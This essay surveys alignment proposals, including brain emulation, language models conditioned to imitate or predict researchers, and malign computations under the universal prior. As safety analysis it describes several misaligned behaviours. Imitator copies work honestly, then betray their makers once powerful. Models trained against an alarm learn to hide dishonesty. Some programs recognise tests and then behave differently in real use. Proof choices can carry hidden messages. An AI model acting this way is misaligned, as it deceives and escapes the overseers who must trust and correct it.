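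Running the model is closer to a solved problem. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons ran on 14,000 graphics processors at about 1/120 of real-time speed. It didn't use a real person's wiring diagram because nobody had one. An emulation also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought even a convincing virtual world would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for the brain.

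Finally, someone has to check the emulation against the original person. Brains are noisy and perhaps chaotic, so even a perfect emulation will drift from what the original would have done. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that it stay within the range expected of that person. The field has no standard test for this, and the scan has killed the person, so the testers must rely on earlier recordings and on people who knew the original. They might notice a lost memory or a changed temper, but they would miss a fault in judgement that appears only after twenty subjective years.

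### A grain of mouse cortex and several flies

The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. That volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up 0.2% of the brain. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In a similar volume of human cortex, people fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

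Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take about five years, and proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The proofreading figure is probably too high now that software has improved. In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Even with better software, that timetable looks very optimistic, and nobody then had the wiring diagram the emulation would need.

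Shortly after Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate, its chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more limited system. The team had connected an existing model of about 140,000 neurons to an existing virtual body. A few selected neurons steered the body through controllers trained to imitate real flies, and the engineers set by hand how strongly each signal affected the body. Vision hardly influenced the fly's behaviour, and learning and hormones were largely missing.

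Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, an adviser to Eon, said publicly that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Researchers at the University of Washington responded to Eon's claim with a parody, *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body, trained a network to translate between them, and got the fly to walk. The paper's reviewers agreed that Eon's claim deserved a challenge, but they also criticized the parody. *The digital sphinx* had not tested a random network in place of the worm's, and one reviewer suspected that the worm's natural rhythms had helped the fly walk. Still, the experiment shows that getting a virtual body to walk is poor evidence that a brain has been emulated.

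Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) later did more careful work in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They built a model of 172,433 neurons without training it. When they stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, seven behaved as expected. In a virtual body, the model reached 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% for a version with shuffled connections. This seemed to show that the wiring itself guided the fly.

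A month later, in *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt a published fly model of this kind and found that a hand-written rule did the navigating. The network supplied only one number, for how attractive the odour was, so shuffling its connections could ruin the navigation just by making that number wrong. In his own tests of two complete fly wiring diagrams, the models extended their mouthparts for sugar and resisted a push on the leg, but could not walk on six legs or fly stably without added controllers.

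Both papers are preprints, but their results fit the conclusion of *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Flies are also a comparatively easy case. Mineault notes that their wiring varies little between individuals and largely determines what the brain does, whereas learning shapes much of what mammalian cortex does. An emulated researcher would be valuable mainly for what that person had learned.

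### Faster thought and more copies

The speed of an emulation depends partly on how much detail it needs, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation required at several levels of detail, and their estimates differ by a factor of up to 10²⁸. The table applies four of them to a machine performing 10²¹ operations per second. That is roughly what 15 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, could do on this kind of calculation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of about 18 million H100s at the end of 2025.

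| What the model tracks | Operations per second at life speed | Speed on the machine | Subjective time in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 times life | 83 years |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 1/10 of life | 3 days |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1/10,000 of life | 4 minutes |
| Every single molecule | 10⁴³ | 10⁻²² of life | Practically none |

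Sandberg and Bostrom expected human emulation before mid-century if the second level is enough. Their computing estimates may be too high for efficient software. According to the memo's calculations, a fairly detailed model could run on 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, mostly because it would update a synapse only when a signal reaches it.

Adding chips doesn't automatically make an emulation think faster. The emulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, and the chips must synchronize before starting the next step. At the speed of a living brain, they have 100 microseconds for each step. At 1,000 times that speed, they have 0.1 microseconds, in which light travels only 30 metres.

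The memo estimates that one emulation needs about 20,000 H100s, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. Each chip would take about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons. Together with the time the chips need to exchange signals, this limits an emulation on today's hardware to roughly five times the speed of a biological brain. At that speed, 83 subjective years would take almost 17 calendar years. Denser machines could shorten the calculation, and the chips may not need to communicate at every step, because signals between distant neurons can take a millisecond or more. But a thousandfold speed-up would require computers very unlike present data centres.

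Operators could run more copies instead. In one month, 200 emulations running at five times life speed would also do 83 person-years of work. They would need four million H100s and cost about $5.8 billion, at the memo's price of $40,000 an hour per emulation. A thousand living researchers, paid $200 an hour, would do the same amount of work in that month for about $32 million.

Many short periods of work are also worth less than one long one if each discovery depends on the last. Suppose a tenth of a research programme has to happen in sequence and the rest can be divided freely. The gain from 200 copies over one is then

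1 / (0.1 + 0.9/200) ≈ 9.6.

If a tenth of a research programme must be done in sequence, even an unlimited number of copied researchers could not make it more than ten times faster. Researchers who think twice as fast would finish the whole programme in half the time. Copies are well suited to checking proofs or trying many approaches at once. They help less with philosophy, where people may need years to see what is wrong with an idea.

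### Sealing a machine that people own

Unlike a computation that exists only as a definition, a program running in a data centre is open to interference. Its operators can stop it, read the researchers' notes or edit their memories, so keeping it sealed depends on engineering and law.

Operators could control the team's answer without altering the researchers' minds. They could save the team's starting state, give it a briefing, read its conclusion, then restore the saved state and try a slightly different briefing. If 2% of briefings lead the team to endorse the operators' preferred plan, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one endorsement, and the public might see only that result.

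One defence is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the starting data in advance and have several independent organizations run the same program. The results should match exactly. But many parallel computers add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding, and tiny differences can grow in a simulated brain. Engineers would have to fix the order of every calculation and the source of all random noise, which would probably slow the program. Each extra organization would also be another place where someone could steal the emulated researchers.

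Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data that its operators cannot read, but it commonly slows calculations by thousands of times or more. With even a thousandfold slowdown, an emulation that would otherwise run at five times the speed of a biological brain would need more than eight days to compute one subjective hour. Protected areas on ordinary chips are much faster but require trust in the manufacturer. Neither method prevents an operator from switching off the machine.

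Emulated researchers would need legal protection where engineering cannot protect them, but no country has laws written for emulated people. Whoever holds the file could run thousands of copies of someone at their most rested and delete each one when it tired. They could also try a hundred arguments on saved copies to find one that persuades the person to do the work. If emulations can suffer, treating them this way could be a terrible wrong. It would also spoil the research, since people under threat have reason to sabotage their work or write what their owners want to read.

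With a perfect seal, nobody outside could help if the researchers wanted to stop. The designers could reduce this danger by giving the researchers a switch that ends the run from inside.

### Does emulation research make AI safer?

An emulated person would have human values from the start, so nobody would have to specify them or train them in. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the related hope that AI built like a human brain would be easier to align. A good brain scan might be useful even if no computer could run it, because it could identify the person in Christiano's definition.

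One worry is that partial results would help companies build brain-like AI before anyone can emulate a person. The main missing piece of an emulation is the rules by which synapses learn, which are also what AI developers would most like to borrow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI progress by an expected day or so, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. This average can hide a small chance of a large breakthrough, but the memo's more generous estimate, which allows for one, is still only a few days for each year until advanced AI arrives. The risk also depends on the method. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that people could copy a brain from its low-level details without understanding how it produces intelligence, and a project that did this would produce less that AI developers could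 use.

Timing is a stronger objection. The memo predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work) within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and does not expect a human emulation by then. Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for neurons to grow in the laboratory, test the method on mice and scan a brain. The memo estimates that these steps would take at least six months and probably more than a year. By then, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

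That comparison assumes people can trust the AI models, which is the problem the emulated researchers were supposed to solve. According to the memo, however, developers can examine and test a language model far more thoroughly than an uploaded person, who might turn out "effectively drunk or insane". This is a serious objection to the first emulations, but years of testing could weaken it.

Emulated researchers would have those years only if governments stopped AI development after AI became good enough to help build emulations but before it became too dangerous. The author gives about a 1% chance that the world agrees on such a moratorium and that emulations would be useful. In that case, spending $100 million now would bring emulations forward by about nine days. Both numbers are guesses, but unless they are badly wrong, supporters of the plan would gain more from making a moratorium likely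 and durable than from funding more brain scans.

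## Language models as stand-ins for researchers

Emulating a researcher's brain requires a scan that nobody can make yet, but researchers have left a large written record of their thinking. A language model trained on such text can continue a document in the manner of its author. Some alignment researchers therefore want models to stand in for people, either by predicting what researchers would write after years of work or by imitating one person. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, call the more ambitious form a cognitive emulation, which reproduces how someone thinks without copying the biology of their brain.

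### Asking for a document from another world

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* treats the trained model as a distribution over possible worlds. A prompt sets a condition, and the model returns text from worlds that meet it, weighted by how likely those worlds are. The model has no preference among these worlds, so it may be safer to use than an agent. At the limit of its ability, it could simulate a world whose inhabitants do alignment research.

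Adam Jermyn developed prompts for this purpose in *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). They introduce Alice, a fictional researcher who is about to write about alignment. A researcher described only as brilliant might be overconfident, so the prompt lists mathematical problems Alice has solved. If people have already solved those problems, the list doesn't establish that she is much better than the best living researchers. A stronger prompt credits her with solving 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment, and adds that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions.

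Jermyn's follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, favours a plan called Patient Research. Its prompt describes a world that strictly bans machine learning, where researchers spend thousands of years on an alignment scheme that a machine can verify. The ban, like the empty planet in the simulated civilization, is meant to keep AI away from the researchers. Jermyn thought the plan would do very well with a perfect model.

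In a discussion of the idea, a defender imagined a model that represents human thought accurately without simulating individual cells. A critic replied that such a model would have to run for a very long time to follow two thousand years of research, or its account would soon diverge from what would really happen. The critic also saw no reason to think that a prompt that only primes the model to write well would be safer than asking directly for an alignment textbook. The critic seems right, because a real model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word whether the prompt mentions one year of work or a thousand, so it can report only discoveries it can make while writing.

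In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) tried simple prompts on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. That is a sensible prediction, because a document with that title probably wouldn't contain a full solution. They then presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, the research organization that Christiano founded. This time the model produced text claiming a full solution and describing what the report would cover. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

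Dating the document 2050 doesn't reliably help, because a model trained only on past text may predict a present-day text written as if it came from the future. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. Developers could label every training text with its true date and web address, then prompt the model with a later date and the address of a trusted site.

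### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues expect that as AI improves, an outstanding research paper will become stronger evidence that an AI wrote it. The same has already happened in chess, where a superb game from 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but one from 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. Alice's 47 solutions are therefore stronger evidence of a machine now than they were in 2022. GPT-3.5 gave the author of an article on the future of AI as "an AI writer" when asked after writing it, but as "Sophia" when asked before. This is only suggestive, because the model's later training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

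The predicted author may be a hostile AI that writes to manipulate its readers. This is dangerous even if the model making the prediction is neither hostile nor superintelligent. A human researcher would also give bad safety advice if they did their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

Suppose the model puts the chance that people will publish a full solution to alignment within a year at 1 in 10,000. It puts the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists, and would publish a fake solution, at 1 in 1,000. If the prompt says that a solution has appeared, then

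P(an AI wrote it) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91%.

If the prompt asks only for an advance that people have a 1 in 10 chance of making, the figure falls to about 1%.

The prompt can also include events that make AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the chip factories. One suggestion is a nuclear war that leaves nobody able to build an AI but enough alignment researchers alive to keep working for a long time. But a prompt can supply only observations, such as news reports, and a superintelligence that already exists could have faked them. The probability of such a superintelligence stays at 1 in 1,000, while each added event makes it less likely that human researchers wrote the text. If the model gives the war a 1 in 500 chance and the survivors a 1 in 10 chance of success, the probability of a human author is 1 in 5,000, and the superintelligence is five times as likely to be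 the author.

In 2022, *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* rated the risk of a manipulative prediction as very low and recommended accepting some of it to reduce greater risks, such as running out of time. That argument weakens as it becomes more plausible that a powerful AI already exists somewhere.

Developers could lower the starting probability by training a model only on text from before capable AIs existed, though it would then have less to learn from. They could instead use recent text and remove everything written by AI, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. But some AI text would probably get through, and a superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wanted. Developers could also include reports that all AI companies have adopted a safe method, so that any AI author is likely to be friendly. This requires a method the model expects to work,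 and anyone who knew of one could use it directly.

Hubinger and colleagues regard the problem as serious because, without such precautions, predicting the future is safe only when hostile AIs are unlikely to exist in it, and in that case the approach isn't needed. Even with precautions, they expect the approach to achieve at most roughly what a group of very capable people could accomplish in ideal conditions over perhaps five years. They recommend asking for gradually better work and stopping when the quality no longer improves, since more ambitious requests add danger without improving the results.

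They also warn against feeding the model's output back in as the start of another prediction, the equivalent of QACI's chain of notes. People are much less likely to produce a year's research overnight than over a year, so each time the output is fed back, a hidden AI becomes a better explanation for the research. Running the model separately on different parts of the problem avoids this. But if each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting what a hostile AI would write, 100 runs have a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

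The computation is also not sealed, because people read the predictions and act on them. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, investors may sell and make the prediction come true. Ordinary training neither rewards nor penalizes a model for taking this effect into account, since its predictions never influenced the texts it learned from. A model that took it into account could favour predictions that make the world more predictable, including ones that lead to people's deaths, because living people are harder to predict.

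The operators could commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model to predict what would happen in that case. Other AIs in the predicted world might still anticipate the output and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that the predicted world must contain no powerful AI, friendly or hostile.

### Copies of a named researcher

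When a model imitates specific people, it is clear whose work it should produce. Hubinger and colleagues say that imitation has many of the same safety benefits as predicting people, but that there is no reason to expect an imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. An imitator could still be very productive if it always worked as the person it copies does when well rested and in a good mood.

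Eliezer Yudkowsky has asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. He imagined a funder that holds essay contests about its own mistakes, with judges who always pick a reassuring essay. An AI trained on those decisions would learn to write reassuring essays.

In 2025 a safety researcher proposed training a model to imitate three months of a researcher's work, using Yudkowsky as the example. Copies of that model would together create and check a model that imitates six months of work. Copies of the new model would do the same for a year, and so on. Eight doublings reach 64 years, and twelve reach 1,024. Each model judges a successor only somewhat more capable than itself, so a sudden change in behaviour should raise suspicion. The aim was to hand safety research over to AIs that people had good reason to trust.

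Using a record of what somebody did avoids relying on biased judges, but the record may be too small. A forty-year career contains only 160 three-month periods, and most of the thinking in them goes unrecorded. A model would have to learn how Yudkowsky reasons mainly from what he chose to publish.

A copy might also decide to do its six-month tasks honestly and then betray its makers once it has more power, when it has to build its successor. The researcher who proposed the scheme accepted that this might well happen by default, and thought that preventing it in the early copies was most of what people needed to solve. Honest copies would then work to keep their successors honest. If each doubling had a 95% chance of preserving honesty, the chance that honesty survived would be 66% after eight doublings and 54% after twelve.

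Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train an "actress" to play him without her becoming dangerous. He thought that a mind at that level begins to reflect on itself and make itself more coherent. He compared the scheme to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. The reply was that the chain relies on trust. The last copies would be able to disobey, but the earlier ones would have made sure that they didn't want to.

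Another critic asked what developers should do when they catch a copy planning a betrayal, since training it until the alarm stops may only teach it to hide better. One participant recommended using the alarm only to reject models, then training new ones by a different method. If half of all new copies are dishonest, and the alarm catches 90% of those without flagging any honest ones, rejecting the flagged copies leaves a group that is 9% dishonest. Training against the alarm could, at worst, leave half the copies dishonest and none of them flagged. The critic still thought developers would rarely know whether they had made the copies more honest or only lost the ability to detect dishonesty.

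Even honest copies may not accomplish what one person could with more time, because they face the same limits as parallel emulations and QACI's chain of notes. The scheme's author conceded that it was inefficient, and had offered it mainly to show how trust could be preserved through several handovers. In practice, the author expected developers to train agents with rewards on tasks with checkable answers, and such agents needn't imitate anyone.

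### How well models imitate particular people

The best-known test of imitation concerns ordinary people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The participants then answered standard surveys and played economic games for real money. They repeated both two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own responses were. The researchers gave a language model information about each participant, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own.

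According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the original simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves on the retest. A revised version of the study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, were:

| Method of answering | Answers that match the participant's |
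|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A score relative to people's own consistency, such as the original 85%, makes imitation look easier than it is. On the revised study's questions, always choosing the most common answer would score 75% by that measure while using no information about the individual. The model given both interviews and surveys would score 92%, about two thirds of the way from the common-answer score to that of the person's own retest, so it has a real ability to tell people apart. The best result came from a smaller model specially trained for the task, which scored only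 69.0% before that training.

The simulations did worse at predicting what people do. In the economic games, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.21 for the participants' retest. The simulated players also came closer than real people to the choices that would earn the most money. A stand-in for a researcher would have to reproduce decisions, such as when to abandon a promising idea, and the games give no evidence that a long interview helps with those.

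Simulated groups also gave less varied answers than real ones, and their answers followed ideology more closely. The richer information removed only slightly more than half of these distortions. A community of simulated researchers with the same distortions would have fewer real disagreements, which it would need in order to find its mistakes.

Other work has also been limited to opinions. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares simulated and real people's attitudes to retirement, while *Conditional Endorsement* simulates how adults with different skills judge Canada's AI strategy. A model could do well on such questions and still be unable to continue anyone's research. A published researcher leaves far more text than a two-hour interview produces (about 6,500 words on average), but none of it shows what they would conclude after another fifty years.

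### From predictors to trained agents

Hubinger and colleagues favoured prediction partly because they thought it posed the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of. Predicting text is hard almost entirely because it requires understanding the world, and the goal itself is very simple. "Satisfy human preferences" is much harder to specify, even for a model that understands the world well. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that a deceptive model would have plenty of freedom here, because nobody can check a prediction about a world that never existed.

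The models that people use today have been trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts it to produce more of whatever scores highly. Bereska and Gavves describe the original predictor as a simulator that can play many characters, and argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns it into an agent with particular goals. The more hopeful view, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, is that the model still predicts text, but under a condition set by the feedback.

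There is a mathematical argument for the hopeful view. If training penalizes the model for moving away from its original predictions, the ideal result is

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the text's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as updating a prediction on new evidence. Suppose the original model gives a careful answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and raters score flattery one point higher. The flattering answer's share rises to 23% if β is 1, and to more than 99.9% if β is 0.1. So even in the ideal case, the condition is that raters like the text, which may be quite different from a careful researcher having written it.

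Real training departs from this ideal. Models often settle on one successful kind of answer and stop producing equally good alternatives. Training might also discard everything except the goal-seeking machinery that the model had used to predict people. Or it might produce a model that has some simple goal of its own and that works out what the raters want and supplies it. If any of this creates an agent, a prompt about a world without AI gives no protection, because the agent can write in Alice's style while pursuing its own ends. Going back to the original predictor would avoid the problem, but Hubinger and colleagues found it difficult to get sensible text from such a model.

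One researcher taught that language models are safe simulators, that reinforcement learning is what makes them dangerous, and that a small amount of it would leave them safe and useful. The researcher later retracted this. The claim was roughly true of models that couldn't yet do research, but research requires choosing actions for their consequences and finding ways around new obstacles. Any model that can do that must pursue goals in some sense, however it acquired the ability. A true simulation of a person would be safe, since it would have that person's goals. But developers aren't trying to build models that remain faithful to a person while they learn and reflect, and the researcher expected that doing so would reduce the models' competence too much.

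A critic replied that research might require only goals that change with the context, which seem much less dangerous than one goal pursued everywhere. The researcher thought such goals would be unstable, because a person who ignored free money on Tuesdays, for example, would be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change.

Another participant questioned whether even a pure predictor simulates the writer of a text. Suppose the training data contain weakly scrambled messages, each followed by the original. The writer started with the original, but a good predictor must learn to unscramble the message, which the writer never had to do. Someone replied that a model would fail to learn this if the code were strong enough, and that experiments with codes of varying difficulty could show how far models work as simulators. If the objection is right, a model that predicts a researcher's text may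 do so by methods the researcher never used, and those methods may be less trustworthy than the researcher.

Others argued that models with only human-level ability could produce enough research if developers ran many copies. The researcher who had changed position might be persuaded if people had such models for more than two years with no increase in capability. Without that guarantee, the researcher expected developers to respond to slow alignment progress by making the models smarter.

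## Unlimited computing and malign computations

If progress is slow, the designers of a sealed computation may also be tempted to add computing power, which would give the simulated researchers more subjective time and better tools. With unlimited computing power, the researchers could run every program up to a certain length and keep whichever one solved their problem. But some of those programs would simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants. If these inhabitants realized that someone would use the program's output, they might shape it for their own ends. A program whose inhabitants do this is called a *malign computation*.

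Such a program might be very short. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, estimated the length of one that runs the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The rules take about 6 bytes in the most compact programming language Xu considered. A starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life might take another 8, and an instruction for reading out one cell another 2, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The 8 bytes are a guess, because nobody has seen intelligence arise in the Game of Life, and Xu's full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ programs of 128 bits. No real computer could run them all, but the person in Christiano's 2012 definition could with one command.

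### How agents inside a program could control a prediction

The danger can arise even if no one deliberately searches through programs. Several proposals use the universal prior to locate a person or a file, and this prior favours short programs however long they take to run. In 2011 Christiano warned that a formal definition of a person could fail if a much more powerful agent were simulating that person. The simulator could control the result by changing the person's surroundings without the person noticing. In 2016 he argued that such simulators probably carry most of the prior's weight whenever someone uses it for an important decision.

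Xu uses an analogy to explain why the shortest description of events in our universe might be an indirect one that goes through another universe. The analogy is a version of the programming language Python that requires people to type every letter of an instruction ten times, except inside quotation marks. One command runs quoted text as ordinary Python, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it. If the awkward language had safety features that ordinary Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass them.

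Suppose an AI uses the prior to predict what a certain person will type next. A benign program could simulate our universe from its beginning and then pick out the keyboard. Simulating the universe may take fewer bits than simulating the room alone, because the universe probably started in a simpler state than any room is in now. But picking out the keyboard takes many bits, since nothing in physics marks it.

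A rival program simulates a different universe with equally simple laws, where life evolves. The inhabitants eventually discover that a very short program could generate their world. They reason that people elsewhere may use the universal prior to make decisions, which the inhabitants could then influence. They simulate many other civilizations to find out who relies on the prior, then choose a target, such as our typist.

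The inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot send a signal out of it, but the program that simulates them has to read its output from somewhere in their world, perhaps from one cell of a grid. The inhabitants work out which places a short program would be most likely to read, and write a copy of the typist's data there. While the copy is accurate, no observation can distinguish their program from the intended one. At a decisive moment they write something false, and an AI that trusts the prediction acts on it. The program needs no extra instructions for this, because the inhabitants plan it themselves.

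The lengths of the two programs are

honest program = u + c
rival program = u + o + t.

Here u is the number of bits needed to describe either universe, and c is the number needed to pick out the keyboard from everything in ours. The rival program needs o bits to say where to read its output. It also needs t bits to determine which data the inhabitants copy, but they choose only among data that matter to somebody's decision. A defender of the argument has used the example that one source of data in a quadrillion matters. In that case t is about 50 bits smaller than c. If o is 20 bits, the rival program is 30 bits shorter than the honest one, and its weight is greater by a factor of

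2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824.

The AI would therefore give the honest explanation a probability of about one in a billion. Xu's own rough guesses suggest a similar advantage. The inhabitants can ignore anyone whose version of the prior gives their universe little weight, which might concentrate their efforts by a factor of a million to a billion, or 20 to 30 bits. Ignoring unimportant decisions might add another 10 bits.

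The lead also determines how much the inhabitants can lie. Each program's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what actually happens. With a lead of 30 bits, the inhabitants can give the truth a probability of one in a billion once and only fall level with the honest program. One such lie is enough if the AI is choosing a permanent goal. Xu considers a desperate civilization that uses the prior to construct a utility function for the entire future, and expects the result to represent the values of some simulated universe.

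### Where the argument could fail

One critic thinks the inhabitants could never find the output. Two programs can simulate exactly the same world and differ only in that one outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. The inhabitants can't tell which program is running, so any attempt to send a message is a guess. A failed guess could also end the simulation by making it useless to whoever was running it.

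Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need certainty, and only have to be easier to read than an ordinary camera on Earth, whose makers never considered how it might be read from a program's output. He arbitrarily supposed that one reading rule in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would pick out a given camera, while one in 2⁶⁰⁰ would read the most energetic events in the universe. A civilization that controlled those events would have an advantage of 400 bits, and it could also write its message in many other places. This is the right comparison, but nobody has calculated either number.

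The critic also doubted that a civilization was the shortest way to single out important data. An honest program could include the restriction directly, without simulating anyone else. In the example above, it would win if it could express "data that someone uses for an important decision" in fewer than 20 bits. That is less than three letters of ordinary text, but the 20-bit figure for o was also only an assumption. Christiano's defenders accept that the outcome depends on such constants.

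A reviewer of Xu's essay objected more generally that, given enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any world a computer could simulate, so agents who lie eventually lose their influence. However, nobody knows how much data is enough, and the guarantee does not cover a world that reacts to the predictions. It also gives QACI little protection, because no observation can correct a false answer to a counterfactual question. A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* noted that a predictor with its own goals could lie only about counterfactuals.

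In that essay, Wyeth (2025) describes a partial change of mind. Wyeth had thought there was no attack, because if the universal prior favours the view that we live in a simulation, we should accept that view too. But the prior treats a predictor as something outside the universe, so it makes the predictor's data no more likely to come from a robot's sensor than from, say, the middle of a star. That the data does come from a sensor then looks like a coincidence. The hypothesis that we are in a simulation run by beings who care only about decision-makers explains this apparent coincidence, and so gains weight that it doesn't deserve. Wyeth compares this reasoning to "I think, therefore God exists."

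Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", because the hostile universe has to meet many conditions. It must be simple, and it must produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late date may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants need a great deal of computing power and a strong interest in other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. Each decisive moment that passes without interference is also evidence against them. Wei Dai had already answered this last point, arguing that the simulators can abandon any simulation they have altered and start another from the latest moment at which nothing odd has happened, so the evidence against them need not accumulate.

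Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, argued that the problem would remain even if nobody used the universal prior. In her view, an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, its theories refer directly to its own observations, and it can reason well about other possible universes. She considers the preference for simplicity necessary, and thinks limiting the AI's reasoning would stop working as it became more capable. She would therefore change how its theories refer to observations, which her infra-Bayesian physicalism attempts to do. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* also treats the universal prior as inessential.

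A commenter told Kosoy that no theory about other universes would persuade him to stab his family, and hoped that an AI could similarly stop whenever an exotic argument conflicted with ordinary judgement. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never act, and that if it tolerated some conflict, hostile explanations with astronomically more weight would overwhelm whatever margin it allowed. Her reply is persuasive for an AI that simply adds up the weights, but people do not reason that way, and language models do not obviously do so either.

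For most purposes, the most reassuring fact is that nobody can compute the universal prior, since there is no reason to manipulate a prior that nobody can use. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists this as one of the prior's two well-known problems, along with its dependence on an arbitrary choice of machine. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether simulated agents, who cannot compute the prior either, could understand it well enough to control it. One reply was that problems often have both slow and fast methods of solution, so it would not be surprising if agents could understand the prior without being able to use it.

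This reassurance is much weaker for sealed computations. A formal goal can depend on the prior without anyone computing it. The goal also has to specify which machine the prior uses, so simulators would know which version to target. Xu also notes that a civilization with enormous computing power might start using a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody thought of the idea. The researchers inside Christiano's definition would be such a civilization.

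### Searching for a program that works

Researchers with an unlimited computer could attack any problem with a testable solution in a simple way, by trying programs in order of length until one passed the test. But a hostile program that recognized the test could also pass it, then behave differently when the researchers used it for real work. Leake advises that such a search either avoid hostile programs altogether or sanitize everything it takes from them.

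Sanitizing works best when a question has only one correct answer. If the researchers ask for the prime factors of a large number, they can check the answer by multiplying the factors, and a hostile program has no freedom to choose among correct answers. A theorem, however, may have many proofs. If a million proofs would pass the checker, the program can hide a message of about 20 bits in its choice of proof. The researchers can avoid reading the proof and record only that one exists. They can't take a similar precaution with a design for a good society, because they have to study the design to judge it.

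*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes this problem for a search through possible futures, an idea inspired by Christiano's proposal. A siren world is a terrible future that looks irresistibly good on inspection. Good futures might be far more common, since hiding misery takes extra machinery. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 futures that pass inspection are good. A random choice among them then has only a 0.1% chance of picking a siren world. But choosing the most attractive one could raise that chance to almost 100%, because everything in a siren world can serve its appearance. A longer search makes this worse, since it turns up more extreme examples.

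### A hostile AI built by the researchers

The danger can also come from the researchers' own work. Outside the sealed computation, scarce chips and electricity limit what a reckless programmer can do. An unlimited computer removes that limit and makes crude designs powerful. Theorists have already exactly described an agent called AIXI, which predicts the world with the universal prior and chooses whatever actions bring it the most reward. It is useless on real machines, but an inhabitant with vast computing power could write something close to it in a short program.

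The risk therefore grows with the subjective time the proposals are meant to provide. Suppose each researcher has one chance in 100,000 of running such a program in any given year. A group of 50 then has about a 0.5% chance of doing so over ten years and about a 39% chance over a thousand years. Careful institutions might lower the yearly risk, but they would have to keep it low for as long as the research continued.

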